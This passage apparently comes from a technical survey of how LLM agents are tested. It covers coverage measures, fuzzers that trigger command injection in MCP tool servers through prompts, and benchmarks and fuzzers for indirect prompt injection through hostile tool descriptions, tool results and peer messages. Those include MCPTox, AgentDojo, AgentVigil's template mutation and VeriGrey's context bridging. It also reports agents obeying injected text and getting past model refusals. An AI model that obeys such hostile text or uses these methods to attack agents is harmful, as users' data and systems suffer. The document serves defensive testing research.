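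The link between RACC and faults is less consistent. In a pool where 70% of the jailbreak attempts had failed, the top half of RACC's ranking contained about 110 successful jailbreaks on average, compared with 89 in the top half of the neuron ranking. But on one model, Vicuna, adding successful jailbreaks from SorryBench raised the combined score by 7.63%, and adding ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 7.62%. There, a higher score didn't indicate that the tests were better at breaking the model.

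RACC needs the model's hidden states, so the tester must be able to run the model or have a provider that returns them. Companies that sell access to a model usually return only its output. A tester could run RACC on an open model instead, but the directions and scores would describe that model, not the deployed one. When the hidden states are available, RACC takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the model per prompt. On Vicuna, even 20 calibration prompts largely gave the expected pattern.

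For agents, the larger limitation is that RACC scores the model's input rather than the agent's actions. "Delete the duplicates of T-1042" is an ordinary request, and it would get the same score whether the agent then deleted the right tickets or the wrong ones.

### Written requirements as a denominator

Coverage could also be measured as the share of requirements that the tests check. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to programs that a language model writes from a description. The method splits the description into sentences and treats each as a requirement. It then prompts a model to judge whether a given test follows from the description, and measures the model's confidence.

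Next, the method gives one requirement more influence by changing the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the text affects the calculation. If the model becomes more confident by at least a set margin, the test covers that requirement. Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

Tambon and colleagues found that higher prompt coverage was associated with a higher chance of detecting a fault, even after they accounted for the number of tests. The benefit shrank as the test suites grew. They then had GPT-4.1-nano write extra tests for 88 faulty programs. Those tests detected 43 of the faults when the researchers marked the uncovered requirements in the description, and 16 when they marked the uncovered lines in the code.

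That gap may overstate the value of the measure. In the second condition, the model saw the faulty code and may have copied the code's mistakes into the tests' expected results. Those tests triggered 54 of the 88 faults but failed to detect most of them. The experiment also never showed the model the description without coverage marks, so it can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the description.

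The method needs access to the model's attention weights, and Tambon and colleagues tested programs rather than agents. A tester could apply the underlying idea without the weights. If the support-desk agent's instructions include "ask before deleting a ticket" and "never discuss another customer's ticket", the tester could check by hand that each instruction has several tests. This check wouldn't help with failures that the instructions don't cover.

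### Counting sequences of tool calls

External measures work with any model because they use only the trace. The most natural one is the number of different tool-call sequences the tests have produced. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this measure. In an experiment with GPT-4.1, its fuzzer achieved 70.7% of its attack goals when it used new sequences as feedback and 59.6% when it didn't.

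The result depends on what counts as a different sequence. Zhang and colleagues record each tool's name and arguments. For the support desk, searches for "refund" and "refunds" would then count as different, so trivial changes in wording could keep producing new sequences. If only the names were recorded, deleting the right ticket would look the same as deleting the wrong one. A compromise is to replace each argument with a category, such as "ticket the user named" or "another customer's ticket".

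A tester can also raise the count without testing anything useful. Asking the agent to repeat a search two, three and four times gives three sequences, although a harness can prevent this by merging repeated calls. Expressing coverage as a percentage would require a maximum sequence length as well. With two tools, there are 62 possible sequences of one to five calls, including five deletions in a row, which few reasonable requests would cause.

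### The uncovered rate

An auditor can look for failures that a test suite would miss, instead of measuring the suite in isolation. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) do this for agent safety benchmarks in *Who Tests the Testers?*, using a system called SafeAudit. They reason that a benchmark covers a failure if fixing the failures the benchmark reveals would also fix that one.

SafeAudit first turns the benchmark into rules. For each test case, a language model writes a rule that begins with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" and is specific enough to prevent the unsafe behaviour. A rule for the support desk might be "MUST ask which ticket the user means if a search returns more than one". A program then repeatedly picks the rule that makes the most remaining cases safe, and people remove any duplicates. This left 7 to 20 rules for each simulated environment, such as email or travel booking.

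A language model also generates new test cases. It starts with patterns, which are chains of tool calls in which something could go wrong, and turns each into realistic user requests. The main experiments used 25 patterns with 20 cases each, or 500 cases per environment. SafeAudit runs the agent on these cases, applying the benchmark's rules one at a time and removing the cases that a judge model rates as safe after each rule. The uncovered rate is the share of the 500 cases that are still unsafe after the last rule. In the email environment with GPT-4o-mini, 282 cases remained, a rate of 56.4%.

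These are the averages over the four environments that Chen and colleagues took from each benchmark:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

Chen and colleagues summarise their findings as more than 20% of unsafe behaviour left uncovered, but the rate was lower for some benchmarks and agents. AgentHarm averaged below 20% with all three models, and GPT-5's rates ranged from 6.6% to 13.4% in the five Agent-SafetyBench environments where they tested it.

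The rate is also a share of the cases that the auditor generated, not of all possible failures. Chen and colleagues compared SafeAudit with two simpler generators, whose cases gave rates of 31.8% and 40.0% for the same email environment, agent and benchmark. SafeAudit pushes the rate up by prompting the model to discard failures that simple rules would easily block.

A benchmark with more rules can appear more complete than it is, because SafeAudit runs a case again with each rule and removes it after one safe run. Each added rule therefore gives the case another chance to pass by luck. Suppose an agent handles a request safely 20% of the time by luck, and none of 12 rules changes its behavior. Only 0.8¹², or about 7%, of such cases would remain after all 12 runs.

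The order of the rules and the choice of judge also affect the results. Changing the order gave standard deviations of 5 to 9 percentage points in four environments. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the email figure fell from 56.4% to 45.8%.

An auditor could easily inflate the rate, since 20 variants of a single failure that the rules don't block add 4 percentage points. The rate is more useful for comparing two versions of a benchmark with the same agent, judge and generated cases. The remaining cases are also useful in themselves, because each is a specific failure that the benchmark's rules didn't prevent. In one case, the agent replied to the correct email about an invoice but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious email.

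Chen and colleagues also sort failures by cause and stage to decide whether a failure is new. The five causes are ambiguity, outdated information, missing information, use of the wrong item, and too much trust in outside input. The four stages are finding information, filling in arguments, acting, and checking the result. If a support-desk agent finds two matching tickets and deletes the first, the cause is ambiguity and the stage is acting.

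A tester could use the 20 combinations as a checklist for an agent's test suite. The checklist would be easy to game, because one undemanding test per combination would give full coverage. Also, nobody has shown that suites covering more combinations find more faults.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Statistics offers a way to avoid the denominator. Instead of asking what share of all behaviours the tests have shown, the tester can estimate the chance that the next test will show a new one. The Good-Turing method, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, does this with a simple formula:

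chance of something new ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of runs, and *f*₁ is the number of behaviours that appeared exactly once. Suppose a tester runs the support-desk agent on 200 requests and records the sequence of tools in each run. If 14 sequences appeared exactly once, the chance that the next run will produce a new sequence is about 14 / 200, or 7%.

This works because each run can be treated as if it came last and compared with the other 199. Its sequence is new only if it appears exactly once in the 200 runs, which is true for 14 of them. Strictly, this estimates the chance of a new sequence after 199 runs, but one run makes almost no difference.

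Unlike AgentAssay's path ratio, this formula needs no estimated total, so it works even if the number of possible behaviours is unlimited.

The 7% is only an estimate. If another five sequences appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 12%. The formula also gives zero whenever no sequence appeared exactly once, even though a new sequence could still appear. If all 200 runs produced the same sequence, the chance of a different one could still be as high as about 1.5%.

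Like the earlier bounds on failure rates, the estimate assumes independent runs of an unchanged agent and applies only to requests of the same kind as those tested. It also assumes that the tester keeps sorting behaviours in the same way. If the tester drew the 200 requests from ordinary customer traffic, the 7% does not apply to requests chosen by an attacker to cause trouble.

An adaptive fuzzer breaks these assumptions by design, because it uses earlier results to choose what to try next. Suppose it runs 150 ordinary requests, and every sequence they produce appears at least twice. It then uses 50 runs to try variants of one promising request, and 14 of those runs each produce a sequence that appears nowhere else. The formula still gives 7% (14 in 200), which is wrong for both groups, since the rate among the variants is 28% (14 in 50) and the estimate for ordinary requests is zero.

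The tester can get a valid estimate by stopping the search and running a separate batch of requests, chosen in advance from the traffic the agent should handle. At the 4 cents and 20 seconds per run assumed earlier, 200 runs cost $8 and take just over an hour.

A tester can get a low estimate without useful testing, for example by sending one simple request 200 times. A low estimate also doesn't mean that the agent is safe, because a wrong deletion can have the same sequence as a correct one. If the tester instead records whether the agent deleted the ticket the user named, a wrong deletion counts as a separate behaviour, and the estimate includes the chance of seeing one for the first time.

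## Reaching tool code through prompts

When a test goes through the agent, the model controls whether a tool runs and what input it receives. Dozens of these tests may therefore miss a coding flaw that the first direct test of the tool server could reveal.

### Why a prompt may miss the flaw

Suppose the support-desk server gains a third tool, `export_tickets(query, filename)`, which saves matching tickets to a file. Its code inserts `filename` into an operating-system command without checking it, so certain characters in the name can change the command. This is command injection, the most common type among the 53 reported vulnerabilities described earlier. The schema only requires `filename` to be a string, so a dangerous value is still valid. A tester who hooks the function that runs commands can confirm the flaw with one direct message in about 5 ms.

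The same test works through the agent only if three conditions hold. The model must choose `export_tickets` instead of searching for the tickets and listing them in its answer. It must also pass the filename unchanged, though it might correct an apparent typo, and it must not refuse. If the probabilities of these conditions are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, each given that the earlier ones hold, the flaw appears in 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6% of runs.

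Ten runs would miss it about 54% of the time. The tester needs 49 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Those runs take about 16 minutes and cost about $2 at the prices assumed earlier.

A better prompt can raise the overall rate, but wording that improves one factor may worsen another. If new wording makes the model choose `export_tickets` in 90% of runs, the overall rate triples to 18%. If the same wording also halves the chance that the filename passes unchanged, from 0.4 to 0.2, the overall rate is 9% instead.

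### Which result to act on

The developer now has a direct test that fails every time and an agent test that fails in 6% of runs. The direct result is enough reason to repair the code. Someone who sends the agent 50 requests has about a 95% chance of triggering the flaw at least once. The 6% rate applies to one model with one set of tools, and it may change when the provider updates the model. Other programs may also connect to the same server without going through a model.

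Some developers rely on the model for protection. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, give the example of TaskWeaver, a Microsoft agent whose prompt told its planner to reject requests with potential security risks. They found 34 vulnerabilities in open-source agents and exploited all of them, though in 14 cases they first had to overcome restrictions in the prompt or the model's own safeguards.

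The agent result still helps decide what to repair first. A successful run proves that someone who can only type into a chat window can reach the flaw, which makes it more urgent than a flaw that only a trusted program can reach. A run that finds nothing proves much less, because the search may have used poor prompts.

A direct test can mislead when a tool is designed to run commands, because it will show that the tool runs whatever it receives, as intended. There is no coding mistake to repair, so the developer should restrict who can use the tool and isolate it.

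### How VIPER-MCP works from code to prompt

Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, describe a system that starts from a suspicious line of code and searches for a prompt that reaches it. It handles MCP servers in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and looks for command injection, access to files outside the permitted folder, and requests to addresses that the server shouldn't contact. For `export_tickets`, it would work like this:

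1. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, follows each tool argument through the program. It raises an alert because `filename` can reach a function that runs commands without passing through a check.
2. The alert gives only a file and a line number. A further pass, which Sun and colleagues call anchor queries, finds the smallest function around that line and links it to `export_tickets`.
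3. A language model receives the tool's schema, the relevant code and the type of flaw, and writes four differently worded requests.
4. An agent tries each request on a running copy of the server, while hooks on the sinks record what arrives there.
5. VIPER-MCP keeps the best request, changes it, and tries again.

To compare requests, a judge model gives each one two scores from 0 to 10. The structure score measures whether the agent called the right tool. The parameter score measures how far the test value got towards the sink. VIPER-MCP combines them into a fitness value:

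*F* = *S*(structure) + *S*(parameter) − ρ − κ

The penalty ρ grows by 0.5 each time VIPER-MCP picks that request as a starting point, and κ grows by 0.5 each time it picks any request aimed at the same path through the code. For example, request A scores 10 and 3, and VIPER-MCP has already picked it four times. Request B scores 7 and 5 and has not been picked. Both aim at the same path, so κ is 2 for each. A's fitness is 13 − 2 − 2 = 9, and B's is 12 − 0 − 2 = 10. VIPER-MCP picks at random among the five fittest requests, with better odds for fitter ones. If A and B are the only two requests, B is twice as likely as A to be picked next, although A has the higher total before penalties.

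One of two mutators then changes the chosen request. If the agent called the wrong tool, the structure mutator rewrites the task around the test value. If the agent called the right tool but the value didn't reach the sink intact, the parameter mutator changes only the value. Separating these changes reduces the risk that improving the tool choice will disrupt how the value is passed, or vice versa.

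One of the vulnerable servers, context-sync, shows why the trace matters. In the first round, the agent called the right tool but supplied an ordinary file path. By the third round, the mutator had produced a suitable test value, but the agent made it harmless before sending it. VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds in all. A tester who looked only at the prompts and final answers might have concluded after three rounds that the server handled the value safely, even though the server had never received it.

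### What VIPER-MCP found

Sun and colleagues ran the system on 39,884 open-source repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. So far, 67 have CVE identifiers, the standard public reference numbers for vulnerabilities. A finding counted only if the agent called the intended tool, the test value reached the sink, and the run had an observable effect.

This strict rule makes the 106 findings convincing, but they don't reliably show how common such flaws are. Some servers need outside services that weren't available during the scan, and VIPER-MCP can't confirm a flaw in a server it can't run. It also doesn't look for SQL injection or missing permission checks. Sun and colleagues built a simple agent for the tests, and a product that asks the user to confirm risky calls might have blocked some of these attacks.

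They also compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws:

| Scanner | What it examines | False alarms | Missed vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | The running server | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | Tool descriptions and server metadata | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |
| VIPER-MCP | Source code and the running server | 0 (0%) | 10 (7.7%) |

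The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers were in the test set only because VIPER-MCP had found their flaws. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of flaw that the system doesn't model, so all ten must be among the other 63 servers, a miss rate of about 16%. That is still low, but Sun and colleagues don't give the other scanners' rates for the same 63. VIPER-MCP also raised no false alarms on 130 clean servers, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.3%.

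Further experiments removed one part of VIPER-MCP at a time to measure what each contributes. Without the link between alerts and tools, it missed 45 flaws instead of 10. It missed 53 when it picked its starting requests at random and ignored fitness, and 44 when it used a single combined mutator. None of these experiments sent test values straight to the tools, so they don't show how many of the flaws a static alert and a few direct messages would have confirmed with far less effort.

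### AgentFuzz and single prompts

AgentFuzz, by Liu and colleagues, is an earlier, similar method. It tests complete agent applications, so it can also find sinks outside the tools, such as in the code that parses the model's output. It traces the function calls that lead to each sink, and a language model infers from the function names what kind of request might trigger them. For example, the name `export_tickets` suggests a request to save some tickets.

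AgentFuzz scores each prompt with a different formula:

*F* = 0.5 *S* + 0.5 / *x* − *P*

*S* is a judge model's score, from 0 to 10, for how closely the functions that ran match the intended ones in meaning. The distance *x* is the number of steps in the code between the sink and the nearest point the run reached. *P* is a penalty for repeated selection. With these weights, moving from ten steps away to one step away adds 0.45 to the fitness, which is less than one extra point of *S* adds.

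The experimental results are consistent with this calculation. The full system found 34 vulnerabilities, compared with 26 when it selected prompts at random and 27 when it used distance to the sink as the only measure of quality. Fuzzers that target a particular place in the code commonly use this distance, but here it added almost nothing by itself. Agents often choose a tool by name while they run, so the static map of the code has gaps and many prompts have no measurable distance.

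AgentFuzz also corrects arguments by editing the prompt. Suppose `export_tickets` reaches the unsafe command only if the filename ends in `.csv`, but the agent passed `refunds.txt`. AgentFuzz finds the condition that stopped the run and uses a constraint solver, a program that calculates values to satisfy given conditions, to produce a suitable name. It then finds the longest piece of text that the prompt and the argument share, here `refunds.txt`, and replaces it in the prompt with the new name. This works only if the model copies the text into the argument without rewriting it.

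The 34 vulnerabilities affected 14 of the 20 applications. The system raised no false alarms, whereas LLMSmith, an older static analysis tool, raised 332 and found only 10 of the 34 vulnerabilities. The starting prompts found 25 vulnerabilities on their own, so mutation contributed less than the design might suggest. With generic starting prompts instead, the system found only 19.

Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 97% of the known vulnerabilities, but AgentFuzz itself had found almost all of them. In a more informative test, they manually examined 83 of the roughly 800 sinks that AgentFuzz had not flagged and found one real vulnerability. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten in total, but this estimate is very rough because it rests on one case. In that case, the agent stored the harmful text during one request and used it unsafely during the next, so no single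 prompt could trigger the vulnerability.

### ChainFuzzer and flaws that need several tools

A similar delay can occur within one request if the agent uses several tools. Suppose the developer repairs `export_tickets` and adds `build_report(file)`, which treats the contents of a saved file as a template. If a customer's ticket contains text that the template engine would run as code, `export_tickets` correctly saves the ticket and `build_report` then runs the text. Testing either tool alone with ordinary tickets would not reveal this flaw.

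*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searches for such combinations in three stages. It first identifies tools whose inputs can reach a sink, such as `build_report`, and works backwards to find tools that could supply those inputs. It links two tools if one returns a value that fits the other's argument, or if one stores data that the other reads. Many of these links are impractical, so a language model discards chains that no realistic task would need.

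Next, ChainFuzzer writes a prompt for each chain and repairs the prompt if the agent fails to follow the chain. For example, if the agent calls `build_report` before the file exists, ChainFuzzer compares the trace with the intended chain, identifies the missing file as the cause, and adds an instruction to export the tickets first. It keeps the parts of the prompt that worked. It accepts a prompt once the agent follows the whole chain in five consecutive runs. This standard is modest, since a prompt that works 80% of the time has a 33% chance of succeeding in all five runs.

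In the last stage, ChainFuzzer puts a harmful test value in either the user's request or outside content that a tool reads, then checks what happens at the sink. If the model refuses or weakens the value, ChainFuzzer tries other forms of it.

The 20 open-source applications in the study had 998 tools, of which 199 could reach a sink. ChainFuzzer extracted 2,388 chains and found stable prompts for 2,213. It reported 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of them needed more than one tool.

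Prompt repair made the biggest visible difference, raising the share of runs in which agents followed the intended chain from 27.05% to 95.45% on a sample of 200 chains with ten runs each. But following a chain doesn't prove that data flows along it. In a manual check of the same 200 chains, only 183 had all genuine links, but 185 received stable prompts, so at least two stable prompts led the agent through a chain with a false link. The check at the sink is necessary to catch such cases.

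Another experiment shows that a model's caution can hide many flaws in tool code. Wu and colleagues took 100 confirmed vulnerabilities and repeated the original test value five times for each. Only 18.2% of the 500 runs triggered the flaw, compared with 88.6% when they used five varied forms of the value. The sample favours the full system, which had already confirmed every flaw in it, but most attempts with the original value still failed on code known to be vulnerable.

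For command injection, which accounts for 121 of the 365 findings, ChainFuzzer counts a success when the test value influences what reaches the command function, even if nothing harmful follows. VIPER-MCP's scan excluded tools that exist to run commands, but Wu and colleagues describe no such exclusion, and their main example ends with a tool for executing files. In some of the findings, an agent may therefore have passed untrusted data to a tool that was working as intended. These cases still need attention, but the remedy is different. Wu and colleagues suggest labelling each value with its origin, so that a tool expecting a command can reject text from a web page, for instance.

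Wu and colleagues also removed parts of ChainFuzzer one at a time. It found 96 vulnerabilities without prompt repair and 132 without varied test values. Without chain extraction it found 63, exactly the number that need only one tool, so that result mostly follows from the definition. They didn't compare ChainFuzzer with any other tool.

A tester could also call the tools directly in the order given by the extracted chains. That would test the code without prompt repair, but it would not test whether the agent would ever combine the tools that way.

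### ToolFuzz and misleading descriptions

Some failures appear only in tests that go through the agent, because the tool itself works correctly. The description of `search_tickets` doesn't mention whether the tool returns closed tickets. A direct test would pass, but an agent might tell a customer with a closed ticket that no complaint exists.

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) looks for ordinary errors of this kind. In one case, a user's request for cancer papers from 2020 returned a paper from 2024. The search tool, which queries the PubMed database of medical research, could filter by date, but its description didn't explain how, so the agent added "2020" to the search words. After the researchers added the date format to the description, the same request returned a paper from 2020.

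One of ToolFuzz's two methods looks for requests that make a tool crash or return an error. It first fuzzes the tool alone to find a value that fails. A language model then checks that the value is consistent with the tool's description and writes a natural request that contains it. Finally, ToolFuzz runs the agent on this request to see whether the error still occurs.

ToolFuzz uses a form of metamorphic testing to find wrong answers. It sends the agent a group of requests with the same meaning, such as "find refund complaints" and "show complaints about refunds". It flags the group only if the agent's tool calls differ, the tool's replies differ, and a judge model finds that the agent's answer doesn't match an expected one.

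Even with three checks, 534 of the 1,156 prompts (46%) that ToolFuzz flagged for wrong answers were false alarms. With simpler methods, in which GPT-4o wrote difficult requests and judged the answers, more than 90% of flagged prompts were false alarms. ToolFuzz's output is therefore useful for a developer to review but too unreliable to block a release automatically. ToolFuzz found about as many different tool errors as the simpler methods but used far fewer prompts. It found 41 errors with 3,297 prompts, while the simpler methods found 38 with 28,824 prompts and 42 with 20,440.

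Milev and colleagues then had a model rewrite tool descriptions using the errors they had found. For a terminal tool, the agent's success rate on file tasks rose from 21.5% to 30.4%, compared with 25.4% for the best rewrite made without using those errors. For a file-management toolkit, it rose from 22.2% to 33.4%, but most of that gain didn't depend on the errors, since a rewrite based only on the old description and the source code reached 31.9%.

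### Feedback, access and cost

The four systems differ in what guides the search and in what the tester has to supply:

| System | Feedback | Access needed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | Tool called, and how far the test value got | Source code and a private copy of the server | About 15 minutes per server |
| AgentFuzz | Meaning of the functions that ran, and distance to the sink | Source code and an instrumented agent | 3.5 CPU hours and 0.69 million tokens per application |
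| ChainFuzzer | Differences between the trace and the intended chain | Tools' source code and an instrumented agent | 3.4 hours and 6.04 million tokens per application |
| ToolFuzz | Tool errors, and disagreement between equivalent requests | A tool that the tester can run locally, to find tool errors; descriptions and traces, to find wrong answers | 3,297 prompts for tool errors and 2,521 for wrong answers |

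A tester who can reach a server only over the network can't use the hooks or the static analysis, but can still send direct messages based on the schema and use ToolFuzz's comparison of equivalent requests.

AgentFuzz used about 410,000 tokens per vulnerability and ChainFuzzer about 330,000, but these figures are hard to compare because the two papers counted vulnerabilities differently. ChainFuzzer's total may also leave out tokens that the tested agents used. It comes to only about 512 tokens per tool call, but a model normally reads the descriptions of all its tools before each call, and these applications had 50 tools on average. Testing all 39,884 repositories one after another would take about 14 months at VIPER-MCP's speed of 15 minutes per server.

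### How much depends on the model

VIPER-MCP's developers were the only ones of the four groups to test many combinations of models. They tried five models in the role of the agent and the same five as the writer and judge of the test requests, on the 130 vulnerable servers:

| Model that wrote and judged the tests | Servers with a triggered flaw, across the five agent models |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83–88 |
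| Llama 3.3 70B | 70–80 |
| GLM-4-32B | 71–75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20–29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0–2 |

Changing the model behind the tests altered the result by more than 80 servers, compared with at most ten for changing the agent's model. A low count may therefore mean that the tester's model was unsuitable, and is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored near zero because it refused to write the test requests. But when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the requests and Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the agent, Claude triggered flaws in 83 servers. A model that refuses to help with an attack when asked openly may still make the tool call that completes one.

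The main result also depends on the model. VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 120 of the 130 servers when GPT-5.4 filled every role, but in only 84 when GPT-5.4-mini did. Switching to the smaller model lowered the count about as much as removing one of the system's main components.

AgentFuzz's results come from GPT-4o alone, and ToolFuzz's from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. ChainFuzzer used GPT-4o to write prompts for agents running on GPT-5.1. Newer models may choose tools more accurately, copy arguments more faithfully or refuse more often, and some of these changes would raise the rates while others would lower them. For each confirmed flaw, a tester should therefore keep both the prompt and the direct message that reproduces it. The tester can use the direct message to check the repair whatever model the agent uses, but must run the prompt again whenever the model changes.

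## Testing the agent with hostile tool replies

An agent can do harm through indirect prompt injection even if its tools have no coding flaws. To test for this, the tester keeps the user's request ordinary and puts hostile text in a reply from a tool server or a peer agent.

Suppose a user asks the support-desk agent to find complaints about refunds, and the server returns this result:

```json
{"resultType": "complete",
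 "content": [{"type": "text",
   "text": "1 ticket: T-1042, (whatever the customer wrote)"}],
 "isError": false}
```

The customer's ticket may describe a double charge or contain instructions to delete another ticket. Both are strings, so both satisfy the protocol and any `outputSchema` that allows free text. A schema could stop the attack only by excluding free text, for example by allowing only ticket numbers and dates, but then the agent couldn't read the complaints.

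The model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that the scaffold turns the whole conversation into one sequence of text, in which only special markers separate the user's request from a tool's output. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in a tool's output, but the tester still has to measure how often it does.

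Each test also needs a control run with a harmless ticket. If the agent deletes T-1050 in both runs, the hostile text isn't the cause.

### Descriptions, results and peer messages

Hostile text can reach the model from three sources:

| Source | When the model reads it | Support-desk example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Before any call, in every conversation | Another server's tool has a description with orders about `delete_ticket` |
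| Tool result | Straight after a call | A ticket's text asks for a deletion |
| Peer agent's message | When a task or an answer arrives | The billing agent passes on a request for a deletion |

Each source of hostile text needs its own tests. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) moved hostile text designed for tool results into tool descriptions, where it succeeded in at most 0.1% of cases on a small model, Qwen3-8B. Text written for descriptions succeeded in 41.8% of cases on the same model with reasoning on, and in 14.0% with it off. One likely reason is that a tool result is the newest text in the conversation, while a description is one of many, and hostile text in it has to specify when its instruction applies.

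MCPTox is a benchmark of hostile tool descriptions, based on 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. For each case, the harness adds a tool with a hostile description to a server's genuine tools, sends an ordinary request, and records which tools the agent tries to call. The hostile tool doesn't have to run, because its description is meant to make the agent misuse a genuine tool.

The attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average across 20 model settings, and in 72.8% with o1-mini, the most vulnerable. The most effective kind changed one argument of the tool call, such as the recipient of an email, without changing which tool the agent chose. Every model refused fewer than 3% of the attacks. All these models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

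MCPTox's oracle also counts some successful manipulation as failure: if the agent calls the hostile tool itself, the attack fails because it isn't stealthy. This happened in 18.9% of the failed attacks. A tester who wants to know whether the description influenced the agent should count those cases separately.

A description can also change after the user has approved the tool. *MCPXKIT* (2025) lists this "rug pull" among the attacks that go unnoticed because nobody monitors descriptions. A test can use a fake server that offers a harmless description first and a hostile one later, with caching turned off (`ttlMs` set to 0). The harness then checks whether the scaffold asks for approval again.

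### AgentDojo's tasks and checks

AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark for hostile tool results. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments and paired every user task with every attack goal in the same environment:

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attack goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
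| Slack (team messages and web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

AgentDojo launched with 629 test cases and now has more than 900. Its environments contain placeholders for hostile text where an outsider could realistically write, such as the body of an email. AgentDojo also stores the tool calls that solve each user task, which helps testers choose a placeholder the agent will read. Otherwise, an agent could pass because it never opened the hostile text.

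After each run, one function checks whether the agent completed the user's task and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Both are ordinary code that inspects the environment's state. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model to judge runs or simulate the tools, because hostile text could redirect that model too.

AgentDojo reports how often the agent completes user tasks without an attack, how often it completes them under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. All three rates are necessary. For example, an agent that stopped working whenever it read an email would never obey an attacker, but it would also fail every user task that requires reading email.

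A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is unable to do what the attacker wants. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 were often easier to attack, because weaker models tried the attacker's task and failed. One travel goal never succeeded against GPT-4o because it required two unrelated actions, and the agent often did only one. AgentDojo can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent still fails, its failure under attack is little evidence of resistance.

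The wording of the hostile text also matters. A standard message succeeded 45.8% of the time against GPT-4o, but only 23.7% of the time when it addressed the agent by another model's name. A test with one fixed message therefore partly measures how well that message suits the model.

### AgentVigil's black-box search

Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentVigil*, search for effective wording automatically. Their fuzzer sees only whether each attack succeeded, so it needs no access to the agent's code, model or trace. It works like this:

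1. It collects hostile templates from earlier research and online sources, with gaps for the user's task and the attacker's goal.
2. It tries each template on a set of tasks and scores it by its success rate, with a bonus for succeeding where every earlier template failed.
3. It selects a promising template, and a language model shortens, expands or rephrases it, writes a similar one, or combines it with another.
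4. It scores the new template and repeats from step 3.

To select a template, AgentVigil uses a rule called UCB1, which balances good scores against lack of testing. In its standard form, the rule is

priority = average score + √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the total number of trials and *n* is the number for this template. Suppose one template has averaged 0.6 over 20 trials and another 0.4 over two. Their priorities are about 1.16 and 2.16, so the fuzzer tries the second, although its average is lower.

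On AgentDojo, with an agent running on o3-mini, the benchmark's handwritten attacks succeeded on 38% of the tasks and AgentVigil's attacks on 71%. AgentVigil's starting templates alone reached 63%, so they account for 25 of the 33 points of improvement. A short search, with ten rounds of three new templates each, added the other eight.

The results also depended on the target model. The five best templates from the o3-mini search succeeded on 65% of new tasks with the same model, counting a task as a success if any of the five worked. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet they succeeded on 4%, half the rate of the simpler handwritten attacks. A tester who relied on the templates for that model would have judged it safer than the handwritten attacks showed it to be.

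### VeriGrey's greybox loop

Knowing only whether an attack succeeded gives a tester very little feedback. An agent that reads a hostile ticket, looks up another ticket mentioned in it and then stops gets the same result as one that ignores the hostile text completely. The VeriGrey fuzzer distinguishes these cases by recording the agent's tool calls. It uses the sequence of calls as feedback instead of branch coverage, which barely reflects the model's choices.

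Zhang and colleagues wrap each tool in a small logging function and run this loop for one user request at a time:

```
seeds = one standard hostile reply for each attack goal
seen  = tool sequences from one run on each seed
repeat until every goal has succeeded or the runs are used up:
    seed = pick one reply from seeds
    repeat 1 to 3 times, depending on the seed:
        reply = a language model's rewrite of seed
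        trace = run the agent on the user's request with reply
        if the attacker's goal succeeded: save reply as a failure
        else if the tool sequence is not in seen:
            add reply to seeds, add the sequence to seen
```

A seed gets one rewrite for each tool or tool-to-tool transition in its trace that no earlier run contained, and one more if the whole sequence is new. Suppose the support-desk agent has so far only searched, once or twice per run. If a hostile reply makes the agent search and then call `export_tickets`, the tool, the transition and the sequence are all new, so the reply gets three rewrites. A reply that makes the agent search three times gets one, because only the sequence is new.

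The rewriting model receives the attacker's goal, the user's task, the previous reply and the tool calls that reply caused. It then writes a new reply that makes the attacker's goal look like a necessary step in the user's task, which Zhang and colleagues call context bridging. The tool calls indicate what to change. If the agent ignored the previous reply, the new one needs a more convincing link to the user's task. If the agent tried to obey but used the wrong tool, the new reply needs more detailed instructions.

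A real attacker may be able to plant effective text in a ticket without knowing what the user will ask. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, hostile text optimised over several tasks worked at least as well as text optimised for one known task.

### What VeriGrey found

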